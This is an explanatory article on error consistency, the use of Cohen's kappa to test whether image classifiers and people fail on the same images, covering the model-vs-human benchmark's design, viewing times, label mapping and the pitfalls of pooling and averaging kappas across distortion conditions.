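# Error consistency: using Cohen's kappa to compare classification errors on clean and distorted images

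## What error consistency measures and why accuracy is not enough

Error consistency measures whether two image classifiers, or a classifier and a person, get the same images right and wrong more often than their accuracies alone would produce. Suppose two classifiers each label 90 of the same 100 photographs correctly. They may both misclassify the same ten photographs, or they may misclassify two entirely different sets of ten. Each classifier's accuracy is 90% in both cases, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether their errors overlap.

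Whether two classifiers fail on the same images matters when one is used to check the other, because the check helps only on images where the second classifier is right and the first is wrong. It also matters to researchers who want to know whether two systems recognise objects in the same way. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* to study that question. Average accuracy is not enough to tell, because a system can reach the same average in many ways, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) also points out.

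Counting the images on which two classifiers agree is a poor way to measure whether they make the same errors, because accurate classifiers agree often even when their errors are unrelated. Two classifiers with 90% accuracy and independent errors will both be right or both be wrong on about 82% of images, nearly always because both are right. At 50% accuracy, they will agree on about 50%. Error consistency therefore starts from the observed agreement (the share of images that both get right or both get wrong) and uses Cohen's kappa to correct it for the expected agreement, which is the average agreement between two independent classifiers with the same accuracies.

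In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) call error consistency the standard method for comparing the behaviour of neural networks with that of people. It is used in model-vs-human, a 2021 benchmark with 17 sets of altered images and human answers to them, and in Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how closely they resemble the brain.

### Observers, trials and conditions

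An observer, also called a "decision maker" or "classifier", is any model or person that classifies the images. A trial is one observer's answer to one image. Error consistency uses only whether each answer was correct, so it does not depend on the number of categories, as Klein and colleagues note. It also discards information about which wrong answer an observer gave. If one observer mistakes a cat for a dog and another mistakes it for a car, the trial pair counts as agreement because both answers are wrong.

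An image condition is one kind and strength of image change, such as blur at a given level. The unchanged images form the clean condition. Each level of blur is a separate condition because the levels can differ enormously in difficulty. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) counted 65 distorted conditions in the human answers in model-vs-human. In seven of them, human accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy on clean images. In eleven, it was not significantly better than guessing among the 16 categories. Grouping all blurred images together may therefore mix images that people recognize almost perfectly with images that nobody can recognize.

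Most of these conditions consist of out-of-distribution images, meaning images whose statistics differ from those of the images in a model's training data. For example, a black silhouette of a cat is out-of-distribution for a network trained only on ordinary colour photographs. Xu and colleagues point out that it is unclear which images would count as out-of-distribution for a person, who has a lifetime of varied experience rather than a finite, controlled training set. They therefore define the term for people by how far human accuracy falls below its level on clean images.

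In the reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published with *Beyond accuracy* (2020), one reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people see edges and silhouettes all their lives, while the networks had never seen any. The objection is stronger when the aim is to rank people against networks by accuracy than when it is to find out what a network has learned to rely on, because unfamiliar images can reveal differences in what people and networks use to recognize objects. Geirhos and colleagues defend artificial images on this ground. They cite a precedent from neuroscience, where unnatural bar-shaped stimuli helped researchers discover receptive fields, the patches of the visual scene to which single nerve cells respond.

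Distorting the images also produces more errors to compare. On ordinary photographs from ImageNet, the dataset the 2020 networks were trained on, people and networks were both around 96% accurate, so each observer made only about four errors per hundred images.

Robustness is how well a single observer's accuracy holds up when images are distorted, so accuracy is the right tool for measuring it. Reliability is broader, because a reliable classifier is robust and also fails on predictable images when it does fail. Two models might be equally accurate on foggy street scenes, but one fails where the fog is so thick that people struggle too, while the other fails on scenes that look clear to people. The first model is easier to supervise because anyone looking at the image has some warning. Error consistency with people helps assess this predictability, not robustness. For example, two models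 that both drop to 40% accuracy under blur get the highest possible score with each other if they fail on the same images.

### What came from Cohen and what came from Green

Both of the ideas behind the measure are much older than neural networks that recognise photographs.

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to measure chance-corrected agreement between two raters who sort items into unordered categories, according to *Beyond kappa*, a review of such measures by Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999). For example, two doctors who diagnose the same patients will agree on some of them by luck, and more often if one diagnosis is very common, since both will often pick it. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected if each doctor gave diagnoses at their usual rates without regard to the particular patient.

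The other idea comes from research on hearing. In a classic experiment, a listener has to say whether a burst of noise contains a faint tone. Researchers usually played each sample of noise once and reported performance averaged over many samples. In 1964, David Green called such averages "molar". According to *Binaural detection with narrowband and wideband reproducible noise maskers* (Evilsizer, Gilkey and colleagues, 2002), Green held that an experimenter who completely understood the task could predict the "molecular" level, the listener's response on each trial.

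Hearing research also provides an example of what this stricter test can reveal. One simple theory was that listeners judge by the energy in a narrow band of frequencies around the tone. This roughly explains why some noise samples are harder than others, but Evilsizer and colleagues report that energy-based models leave a substantial part of the variation in listeners' responses unexplained. They add that predicting responses trial by trial is impractical because they depend partly on the listener's internal noise and on the preceding trials. They therefore played each of 25 noise samples dozens of times and studied the average response to each.

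Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, apply Green's distinction to vision. A model that matches human accuracy predicts human performance at the aggregate level. Predicting which images people will get right is a much stricter requirement, and Wichmann and Geirhos use error consistency to measure it.

The 2020 method took its unit of analysis, the single trial, from Green. Geirhos and colleagues also cite Green's prediction that accuracy would stop being a good criterion for comparing models of perception once the models became more advanced. That point had arguably arrived, since people and networks were both near the top of the accuracy scale on ordinary photographs. The method took its correction for chance from Cohen's kappa. Kappa usually compares the labels that two raters chose, but error consistency applies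 it to whether each label was correct.

Geirhos and colleagues cite two earlier studies that compared people and networks image by image. They fault both for pooling the answers of all human participants, which hides differences between people. One of the studies also used a score that rose automatically with accuracy. The 2020 method treats each person as a separate observer, so researchers can compare two people, two networks, or a person and a network in the same way.

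Error consistency is not a new statistic, and the researchers who introduced it wrote that they did not consider it an entirely novel method. One NeurIPS reviewer identified it as what psychologists know as Cohen's kappa. Another found the main analysis familiar but had not seen anyone carry it out rigorously on networks and people. The NeurIPS paper did add limits on the values kappa can take and a way to judge whether a value could be due to chance.

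Geirhos and colleagues wanted to learn whether two systems use the same strategy, by which they mean the same algorithm. They argue that shared errors are necessary for this but not sufficient. Their example is Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting procedures that always return the same sorted list but reach it by different steps. A high error consistency score therefore cannot establish that two systems share a strategy, and how much a low score establishes is disputed.

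### Why the name says "error"

The name "error consistency" is slightly misleading, because two observers who are both right on an image also count as agreeing. Geirhos and colleagues concede that it "may sound imprecise at first". They defend it by arguing that people and networks are usually right, so their few errors reveal much more about how they work than the images both get right.

The two classifiers from the beginning show why this defence is reasonable. Each is right on 90 of 100 images, so both must be right on at least 80, however different they are. Each failure they share adds one image to that 80. They are both right on 80 images if they share no failures, 84 if they share four, and 90 if they share all ten. Once the two accuracies are known, the number of shared errors determines how many images both get right and how many only one gets right. If neither observer makes any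 errors, kappa is undefined.

### What kappa of 1, 0 and below 0 means

A kappa of 1 means that the two observers classify exactly the same images correctly. They may still give different wrong answers on the other images, and both may have low accuracy.

A kappa of 0 means two observers agree as often as independent observers with their accuracies would on average. Knowing that one failed on an image then doesn't help predict whether the other did.

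A kappa below 0 means the classifiers agree less often than independent classifiers would, so one tends to succeed where the other fails. The two 90% classifiers that share no failures have a kappa of only about −0.11, because independent classifiers at that accuracy would share just one failure in 100 images on average, which is barely different from sharing none.

Klein and colleagues interpret kappa values between 0 and 1 in terms of copying. If one observer copies a share of its answers from another observer of equal accuracy and produces the rest independently, kappa equals the share copied, so a kappa of 0.3 corresponds to copying 30% of the time. The copying is hypothetical, and the interpretation holds in this simple form only when the accuracies match.

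### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

A researcher who proposes to "compare errors on clean and distorted images" could mean either of two experiments.

The published method compares two observers on the same images within one image condition. Geirhos and colleagues require all observers to evaluate exactly the same stimuli. In one of their conditions, for example, people and networks classified the same 160 line drawings. Clean images are a separate condition with their own kappa, and the method does not compare an observer's answers to clean images with its answers to distorted ones. Later work keeps this design. For instance, *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) computes kappa between a model's and a person's sequences of right-or-wrong answers to the model-vs-human images.

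The other experiment has only one observer. A model classifies a set of clean photographs and then distorted copies of them, and the researcher checks whether it fails on the same ones. Kappa can be computed here because it needs only two paired lists of right and wrong answers, and each copy is paired with its original. It then reflects whether the photographs that were hard for the model before the distortion are still the hard ones after it, whereas a comparison of two observers on the same images reflects whether both find the same images hard.

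If blur never changes whether a model's answer is right, the model scores 1 against itself, which is a sign that it is robust to blur. Two models can score 1 against each other on blurred images even if both get most of them wrong, so that score is not evidence of robustness. Distortion also usually lowers accuracy, which limits a model's kappa with itself. If a model fails on 10 clean photographs and on 40 blurred copies, at least 30 photographs must have gone from right to wrong, so its kappa with itself cannot reach 1 even if all ten original failures persist.

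Xu and colleagues compared human error patterns across conditions using class-level error divergence rather than kappa. This measure compares which categories observers confuse with one another, and it does not require the two sets of answers to be about the same images.

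## Choosing the images and collecting the answers

An error consistency experiment records which images each observer classifies correctly, using the same images for every observer. Geirhos and colleagues also require the observers' accuracy to be neither perfect nor at chance.

The accuracy requirement exists because errors can't be compared if one observer makes none. If one observer is right on every image, the two agree exactly when the other is right. The observed and expected agreement then both equal the other observer's accuracy, so kappa is 0 whatever that accuracy is. Guessing causes a different problem, because when people can't see what an image shows, luck decides whether they are right, and their errors match another observer's only by chance.

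Klein and colleagues suggest aiming for an accuracy of about 75% and never more than 90%. To compare people with several networks of different accuracy, they recommend a human accuracy of 50%, because kappa then equals the share of copied answers, or copy probability, whatever the network's own accuracy. The two targets conflict somewhat, since 50% makes kappa easier to interpret but 75% is closer to normal practice in psychophysics, the experimental study of perception, where researchers want participants to stay motivated.

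### The image sets in model-vs-human

The accuracy that a given distortion level will produce is hard to predict, so experimenters either run a pilot or include a wide range of levels. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) used a wide range. Its benchmark, model-vs-human, has 17 image sets and 85,120 human trials from 90 participants.

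Five of the sets each contain a single manipulation: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The other twelve apply a distortion at two or more levels. These distortions include familiar ones such as blur, rotation and low contrast. Among the less familiar ones, high-pass filtering keeps only fine detail, false colour inverts the colours without changing the brightness, and the three Eidolon distortions scramble local structure. Two more alter the wave patterns that add up to form an image. Phase noise shifts the waves at random, and power equalisation evens out their strengths across images.

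| Image sets | People per set | Images per person | Levels | Levels scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 7 | 800 | 1 | 1 |
| Painting style | 5 | 800 | 1 | 1 |
| Edge drawings; silhouettes | 10 | 160 | 1 | 1 |
| Cue conflict | 10 | 1,280 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour or greyscale | 4 | 1,280 | 2 | 1 |
| False colour; power equalisation | 4 | 1,120 | 2 | 1 |
| Rotation | 4 | 1,280 | 4 | 3 |
| Phase noise | 4 | 1,120 | 7 | 4 |
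| Blur; low contrast; uniform noise; Eidolon I | 4 | 1,280 | 8 | 5 |
| High-pass; Eidolon II | 4 | 1,280 | 8 | 4 |
| Eidolon III | 4 | 1,280 | 8 | 3 |

The twelve sets with several levels come from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), which already included 82,880 human trials. Those answers could not be used to measure error consistency because different people had seen different images. For each participant, the experimenters drew 70 to 80 photographs per category at random from a large pool. This was sensible for measuring average accuracy, since an unlucky selection would affect only one person. But any two participants had few photographs in common, and a photograph they did share might have been heavily blurred for one and barely blurred for the other.

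The 2021 team therefore tested new participants and showed all of them the same images within each set. They also cropped the images to 224 by 224 pixels, the size the networks receive, because many of the 2018 participants had seen slightly larger ones. For edge drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images, they could keep the answers from an earlier study, in which everyone had seen the same images.

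### What a participant does

Participants sat in a darkened room, 107 cm from the monitor, and saw each image at a width of about 5.6 cm. The procedure closely followed the 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues, in which a trial lasted 2.2 seconds. A small square marked the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds (ms), the image appeared for 200 ms, and a noise pattern called a mask replaced it for another 200 ms. The participant then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Five stood for animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five for vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six for everyday objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). Participants who were unsure had to guess.

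Offering 16 choices keeps lucky guesses rare, because someone guessing at random is right only one time in 16, compared with half the time when there are two choices. Each lucky guess adds a random entry to the list of right answers, which weakens any match with another observer.

In 2018, a trial counted as an error if the participant clicked too late. This happened in 1.9% of trials on average, which hardly affects accuracy but matters more for error consistency. A late click may have little to do with what the image shows, and if late clicks were equally common on easy images, they would make up more than a third of the errors of someone who is 95% accurate.

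The order of the images can also create false agreement. People may make more mistakes towards the end of a session, so if everyone saw the same images last, they might share errors on them because they were tired. Geirhos and colleagues recommend shuffling the order separately for each person and matching up the answers by image afterwards.

### A few people in a laboratory or many online

Most of the sets have only four participants, each of whom classified more than a thousand images. Geirhos and colleagues defend this design, which psychologists call small-N, against crowdsourcing, where many people each classify a few images at home. In a laboratory, the experimenter can control timing, screen calibration, viewing distance and eyesight, and keep participants from doing something else at the same time.

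*Can Deep Learning Recognize Subtle Human Activities?* (2020) illustrates the problems with collecting answers online. In this study, 54 workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk judged images that appeared for 50 to 800 ms. The researchers delivered the images as animated files, which controlled the timing only approximately. They recruited only workers with excellent records, but still excluded those whose accuracy was significantly below the group's.

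Inattention distorts error consistency more than it distorts a comparison of accuracies. An inattentive person makes errors unrelated to the image, which push kappa towards 0 even if the person and the network find the same images hard. Small-N data also suit the measure because comparing two observers requires many images that both have classified, and a worker who classifies 50 images can share at most 50 with anyone.

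However, four people may not be typical. The 2018 participants were all students, and one was also an author of the study. Four people also yield only six pairs for measuring how consistent people are with one another, which is the natural standard for judging a network. More people per set would make that standard more reliable, and more images per person would make each kappa more precise, but researchers with a fixed budget have to choose between them.

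Some designs don't allow one person to see every image. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed each participant any given object in only one pose, because someone who has recognised a violin once will recognise it more easily from another angle. They then combined the answers of three participants into one complete list and treated it as a single observer. This makes it possible to compute kappa, but the three participants may find different images hard. Those differences add noise to the list, which probably lowers its consistency with any other set of answers.

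### How long people may look

The 200 ms limit is the most debatable choice in the benchmark. Most of the networks process an image in one pass from input to output, whereas the brain also sends signals back from later stages of visual processing to earlier ones. Geirhos and colleagues used a short presentation followed by a mask to limit the influence of this feedback and make the comparison fairer to the networks. They acknowledge that people might do better with more time, so a network that beats the human accuracy in this benchmark might not beat people who could look for longer.

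How much accuracy people lose at short viewing times depends on the images. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), human performance at 100 ms was 92% of performance at 2,000 ms. Ollikka and colleagues found a much larger loss for objects in unusual poses. They tested 12 people at 40 ms and another 12 at 150 ms, then gave everyone unlimited time, with two possible answers per image.

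| Viewing time | Upright objects, % correct | Rotated objects, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| Unlimited | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| Five networks, for comparison | 99.6 | 67.1 |

When people saw rotated objects for only 40 ms, they were about as accurate as the networks. Ollikka and colleagues used error consistency to check whether they also made similar errors. The networks shared errors with one another significantly more than with these viewers, and the researchers concluded that even hurried people recognise objects differently from networks. This is a better test than most because the people and the networks were nearly equal in accuracy.

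The choice of images weakens the result somewhat. The researchers picked 45 of the 96 rotated images because another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified them. The five networks averaged 54% accuracy on those images and 80% on the rest, while people did about equally well on both. That gap in the networks' accuracy alone would give two networks with otherwise unrelated errors a kappa of about 0.08.

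Ollikka and colleagues reported error consistency only for the 40 ms viewers. With unlimited time, people missed about one rotated image in ninety, which leaves almost no errors to compare. Viewing time therefore affects difficulty as well as the kind of processing people can do, and researchers who lengthen it may need harder images to keep accuracy in a useful range. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) took roughly this approach in *LAION-C*. They gave people 2.5 seconds with heavily distorted images, and kappa between people and networks still fell in the range of the 200 ms experiments. Their images and networks were also different, so this is only weak evidence that the time limit isn't the cause of low kappa.

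### From 1,000 classes to 16 answers

A network trained on ImageNet assigns a probability to each of 1,000 classes, including more than a hundred breeds of dog that few people could name. The experimenters therefore translate the network's output into the 16 categories on the participants' screen, such as "dog". They use WordNet, a database of English words that records which things are kinds of other things, to assign 227 of the 1,000 classes to a category, and they ignore the probabilities of the rest.

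In 2018, the network's answer was the category with the highest sum of class probabilities. From 2020 on, Geirhos and colleagues used the average instead. Summing favours categories with more classes, even when the network gives every class the same probability. If that probability is 0.001, a category with 100 classes has a sum of 0.1 and a category with two classes has a sum of 0.002, while the average is 0.001 for both.

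Averaging can also produce odd results. Suppose a network gives 90% to one breed of dog and 5% to the only class in another category. If there are 100 breeds, the average for dogs is 0.9%, so the other category is chosen with 5%. The justification for averaging is that the 16 categories are equally common in the test, whereas dogs make up a large share of the training classes. A Bayesian correction for this difference gives exactly the average.

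A reviewer of Geirhos and colleagues doubted that averaging was optimal, because the categories may not be as common in the training data as in the test. The correction addresses this problem but assumes that the network's probabilities are meaningful, which is doubtful for heavily distorted images. In the 2018 study, the network ResNet-152 classified almost every image as a bottle when the noise was strong.

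The alternative is to retrain the last layer of each network to choose among 16 answers. The 2021 team decided against this because retraining involves many choices that could bias the result, and because in one small network the last layer holds more than half of all parameters. Researchers should report which method they use, because the same network can be right on an image under one method and wrong under the other.

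Chatbots that accept images need no such translation, but they may refuse to answer or give an answer that wasn't offered. Ollikka and colleagues asked several chatbots to choose between two labels. They counted any other answer as wrong and left out the few images for which a model refused to answer. If one observer skips an image, it has to be removed from the other observer's list too, so that both lists cover the same images.

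For the standard benchmark, the Python package *modelvshuman* automatically downloads the image sets and runs the model on them. According to its documentation, anyone who adds a model should first check that model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. This should catch set-up errors that could otherwise be mistaken for unusual behaviour.

### Conditions that don't count

The benchmark's scores exclude 32 of the levels in the first table. Twelve of these are the easiest level of each graded or two-level distortion, such as 0 degrees of rotation, because they don't test how observers handle unfamiliar images. On the other 20, average human accuracy is below 0.2, while guessing gives 0.0625. The 2021 team saw no point in comparing a network's errors with those of people who can no longer identify the images.

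The 0.2 threshold is fairly lenient. If people either recognise an image or guess at random among the 16 categories, more than a quarter of their right answers at an accuracy of 0.2 are lucky guesses. The rule also ignores the network's accuracy, so a level is kept even if people do well and the network is close to guessing. Apart from dropping the easiest level, the rule sets no upper limit, so greyscale images count however accurate people are on them, although these images may fall outside the range that Klein and colleagues recommend.

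Researchers who want to compare clean and distorted images need the easiest levels that the benchmark discards. They should check the images in those levels, which are not always the original photographs. In the 2018 material, ten of the twelve sets are greyscale at every level. In the noise set, even the images with no noise are greyscale and have only 30% of full contrast.

### Are artificial images unfair to networks?

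One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Geirhos and colleagues objected that it was unfair to test networks on edges and silhouettes, and maintained this objection after the authors replied. The networks had been trained only to classify realistic photographs, so the reviewer saw no reason to expect sensible behaviour on other images and thought the networks' very confident answers might mean nothing. Another reviewer wanted to see results from networks trained on images of this kind. A third pointed out that researchers had designed the images, especially the cue-conflict ones, to be easy for people and hard for networks.

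The accuracies support the third reviewer. An answer on a cue-conflict image counts as correct only if it names the shape, and networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture. The ten participants were between 62% and 86% accurate, and the networks between 12% and 27%. On edge drawings, some networks were only 14% accurate, which is not far above guessing and hardly meets the paper's requirement.

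Geirhos and colleagues defend artificial images by pointing to what they have already revealed in neuroscience and about neural networks. Researchers used images unlike the training data to discover the networks' bias toward texture, as well as adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Artificial images can also separate cues that occur together in ordinary photographs. In a photograph of a cat, both the shape and the fur indicate a cat, so a right answer doesn't show which of them the network used. A cue-conflict image separates the two by combining the shape of a cat with the texture of another object.

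Two results in the 2020 paper also bear on the objection. The gap between people and networks appeared on ordinary ImageNet photographs too, so unfamiliar images can't be the whole explanation, though this comparison had only two human participants and few errors. The second result came from networks trained partly on photographs in painting styles, which teach a network to rely on shape. On cue-conflict images, kappa with people rose from about 0.07 for a standard network to 0.195 for the network that relied most on shape. Training data evidently matter, as the reviewers suspected, but some of the rise may reflect higher accuracy, since a network that relies on shape classifies more of these images correctly.

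Training networks on the test distortions would not solve the problem either, because the test would then measure how well they had learned those distortions rather than how well they handle unfamiliar ones. In the 2018 experiments, networks trained on a particular distortion beat people on that distortion but often failed on others. One network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than guessing on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people.

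The objection is also stronger for drawings and silhouettes, which people have seen plenty of, than for Eidolon distortions and phase noise, which hardly anyone has seen before taking part in an experiment. Those distortions are new to both people and the network, at least if the network trained only on ImageNet.

For networks trained on images from the whole web, it is often unclear which distortions are new. Geirhos and colleagues raised this problem in 2021 for CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with accompanying text. They thought CLIP's training data was unlikely to include many Eidolon or cue-conflict images, but likely to include more greyscale and low-contrast ones. Li and colleagues easily found blurred and noisy pictures in LAION, a large public collection of web images, and concluded that such distortions no longer count as out-of-distribution for models trained on it.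 Kappa is still valid, because it requires only that both observers classify the same images. But a blurred photograph may be unfamiliar to an ImageNet network and routine for CLIP, so a difference between their scores could come from their training images as much as from how they recognise objects.

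## Computing kappa in each image condition and averaging the results

Researchers compute kappa for each pair of observers in each image condition, then average the results. Each calculation compares two observers' answers to the same images. An answer scores 1 if it matches the image's true category and 0 if it doesn't, so an observer's accuracy is the average of its scores.

Both lists have to follow the same image order. If someone accidentally shuffles one, kappa drops to about 0 because the paired answers no longer belong to the same images. The accuracies don't change, so checking them won't catch the mistake. It is safer to match answers by image name than by position.

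### The two-by-two table

Suppose two observers classify 1,000 images in one condition, with these results:

| | Second observer right | Second observer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First observer right | 620 | 180 | 800 |
| First observer wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Kappa follows in four steps:

1. The accuracies are p1 = 800/1,000 = 0.80 and p2 = 700/1,000 = 0.70.
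2. The observed agreement is (620 + 120)/1,000 = 0.74.
3. The expected agreement is p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2) = 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.62.
4. Kappa is (observed − expected)/(1 − expected) = (0.74 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) = 0.316.

In step 3, the first product is the chance that two independent observers are both right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. Step 4 divides the agreement beyond chance, 0.12, by the difference between perfect agreement and chance agreement, 0.38. These two observers couldn't reach perfect agreement, because their accuracies differ.

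In this example, a kappa of 0.316 means that the two observers share twice as many errors as chance would produce. They are both wrong on 120 images, while independent observers with the same accuracies would both be wrong on 60 on average. The table also shows that the second observer is right on 77.5% of the images that the first gets right, but on only 40% of those the first gets wrong. The 40% is probably more useful than kappa to someone who wants to use the second observer to check the first.

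The ordinary correlation between the two lists is 0.327, which is close to kappa. Geirhos and colleagues left correlation out of their 2020 analysis because earlier work had found it unsuitable as a measure of agreement. For right-or-wrong answers, the two measures are equal when the observers are equally accurate, so the choice between them matters little when the accuracies are similar.

Computing kappa on the chosen labels instead would require a 16-by-16 table for the benchmark's categories.

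### Conditions with very few errors

If both observers are right on every image, or both are wrong on every image, the expected agreement is 1 and step 4 divides zero by zero. Code should return "undefined" in these cases. Readers would take a 0 to mean that the errors were unrelated and a 1 to mean that they coincided, when there is nothing to compare.

Kappa is unstable well before that point because its denominator becomes very small when expected agreement is high, as Geirhos and colleagues noticed in their simulations. For example, suppose two observers each make three errors on 160 images. If they share none of the errors, kappa is −0.02. If they share one, it is 0.32, and if they share two, it is 0.66. A single image can therefore change the result from "unrelated" to "about as consistent as the two observers in the table above". This is a particular problem for clean images.

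### Why conditions have to stay separate

It is tempting to put the answers from all conditions into one large table, since more images make kappa less noisy. But this can create agreement out of nothing. Suppose two observers are both 95% accurate on clean images and 50% accurate on distorted ones, and their errors are independent within each condition. With 400 images of each kind, the average results are:

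| Images | Both right | Only first right | Only second right | Both wrong | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 clean | 361 | 19 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| 400 distorted | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| All 800 pooled | 461 | 119 | 119 | 101 | 0.25 |

In the pooled table, both accuracies are 72.5%, so the expected agreement is 0.601. The observed agreement is 0.7025, which gives a kappa of about 0.25, even though one observer's answer doesn't help predict the other's once we know whether the image is clean or distorted. Interpreting this kappa as a copy probability would wrongly imply that one observer takes a quarter of its answers from the other.

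The pooled kappa is positive only because distortion makes images harder for both observers, which their accuracies in the two conditions already showed. Of the first observer's 220 errors, 200 are on distorted images, where the second observer is often wrong too. The second observer therefore misclassifies 46% of the images that the first gets wrong, compared with 27.5% of all images.

With equal numbers of clean and distorted images and independent errors in each condition, pooling raises observed agreement above expected agreement by half the product of the two observers' drops in accuracy. Here that is 0.45 × 0.45 / 2, or about 0.101. If one observer stayed at 95% on distorted images, its drop would be 0, and so would the pooled kappa. Pooling can therefore give a fragile model a higher kappa with a person than a robust model gets, even if neither model shares errors with the person beyond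 chance.

The pooled value also depends on how many images of each kind the experimenter included. The same two observers would get about 0.27 with four clean images for every distorted one, and about 0.13 with four distorted images for every clean one.

Pooling different levels of one distortion has the same effect. If two observers with independent errors are both 80% accurate under weak blur and 30% accurate under strong blur, pooling equal numbers of weakly and strongly blurred images again gives a kappa of about 0.25.

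### Shared difficulty in software and in images

Software engineers have studied the same effect. One way to make a critical system safer is to have several teams write versions of a program independently and run them together, in the hope that they won't all fail at once. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) analysed how often such versions fail on the same inputs. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the key to their analysis is that inputs vary in difficulty, defined as the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen point out in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function* that this variation explains why programs are likely to fail together.

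In the pooled example, the difficulty is 0.05 for every clean image and 0.5 for every distorted one. Multiplying the two observers' overall failure rates gives an expected joint failure rate of 7.6%, but both observers actually fail on 12.6% of images.

That extra 5% matters to the engineer because, if the system will face equal numbers of clean and distorted images, both classifiers will fail together on 12.6% of them. Pooled results are therefore appropriate for deciding whether one classifier can back up another on a known mix of images. They can't establish whether two observers recognise objects in the same way, because any two observers who struggle with blur will appear similar.

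Images also vary in difficulty within a condition. Error consistency is supposed to detect this, but some causes of shared difficulty are uninteresting, and wrong labels are probably the worst. Geirhos and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong. If an image of a cat is labeled "dog", two observers who both answer "cat" are recorded as sharing an error.

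Mislabelled images can raise kappa a lot when accuracy is high. Suppose two observers make independent errors and are 95% accurate on correctly labelled images, but 6% of the images are mislabelled and both observers are marked wrong on all of those. Their kappa would be 0.53 instead of 0. The effect should be smaller with the benchmark's 16 categories, because an answer key that gives the wrong breed of dog is still right if the category is just "dog". Still, a high kappa on clean photographs is a good reason to look at the images that both observers got "wrong".

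Categories could also differ in difficulty; knives might be harder than elephants for everyone to recognise. Researchers could compute kappa within each category, but a condition with 160 images has only ten per category, which is far too few. Separating conditions is a compromise that removes the differences in difficulty that the experimenter created on purpose.

### Averaging over conditions, people and image sets

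After computing kappa in each condition, researchers usually want one number per model. In the 2021 benchmark, Geirhos and colleagues define the error consistency E of a model m with people as an average of averages:

```
E(m) = (1/|D|) Σ_d (1/|H_d|) Σ_h (1/|C_d|) Σ_c κ(h, m; d, c)

D    the image sets          d  one image set
H_d  the people tested on d  h  one person
C_d  the conditions in d     c  one condition
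```

The innermost term is the kappa between the model and one person in one condition. The formula averages these kappas over the conditions in an image set, then over the people who saw that set, and finally over the 17 sets. The conditions that the benchmark scores give 206 separate kappas for each model.

To find out how consistent people are with one another, the researchers put a person in the model's place and compare that person with everyone else who saw the same set.

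Klein and colleagues describe averaging in a different order, over people before conditions. The order makes no difference if everyone saw every condition and every kappa is defined, but it can change the result if a kappa is undefined. Suppose a model's kappas with one person are 0.2 and 0.4 in two conditions, and its kappas with another person are 0.3 and undefined. Averaging over conditions first gives 0.30, while averaging over people first gives 0.325. Researchers who leave out undefined values should therefore report the order they used and how many values they left out.

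Because every image set gets equal weight, an image counts for more if it belongs to a smaller set. The edge-drawing set has 160 images and the cue-conflict set has 1,280, so one edge drawing counts eight times as much as one cue-conflict image. Each of the blur set's five scored levels also has 160 images, but contributes only a fifth as much as the edge drawings. This is fine if the aim is to treat each kind of image change as equally important, but the final score doesn't measure consistency on a typical image from the benchmark.

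Alternatively, one can average the observed and expected agreement over conditions and compute kappa from the two averages. Unlike pooling, this doesn't create false agreement, because if observed and expected agreement are equal in every condition, their averages are equal too. It is equivalent to weighting each condition's kappa by one minus that condition's expected agreement, so easy conditions with few errors count for less.

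For example, a pair might have an observed agreement of 0.95 and an expected agreement of 0.905 on easy images, and 0.60 and 0.50 on hard ones. The kappas are then 0.47 and 0.20. Their plain average is 0.34, and their weighted average is 0.24. The weighted average is arguably better when accuracy is close to perfect in some conditions, because kappa is least stable there. But comparing a new model with published benchmark scores requires the plain average, because the benchmark uses it.

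### What an average can hide

A model could have a kappa with people of 0.45 on five image sets and 0.10 on the other twelve. Its average would be 0.20, the same as for a model with 0.20 on every set, although the first model resembles people much more on some kinds of image than on others.

In the 2021 benchmark, Geirhos and colleagues found that a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its error consistency with people on five image sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images). On the other twelve sets, more accurate models were no more consistent with people than less accurate ones. Someone who saw only the overall average might conclude that greater accuracy slightly increases consistency on every set.

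The ranking of models can also change from one distortion to another. Klein and colleagues ranked the 52 models separately on each of the 17 sets and compared the rankings for every pair of sets. Some pairs gave very similar rankings, but others didn't. The researchers also found that the kappas within a single distortion can be quite uncertain even though the overall averages are fairly stable, so part of the disagreement between rankings is probably noise.

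In many of the benchmark's image sets, the consistency between people rises at moderate distortion levels and falls again at stronger ones. Averaging over the levels of one distortion hides this pattern and probably mixes informative middle levels with levels where people make too few errors or mostly guess.

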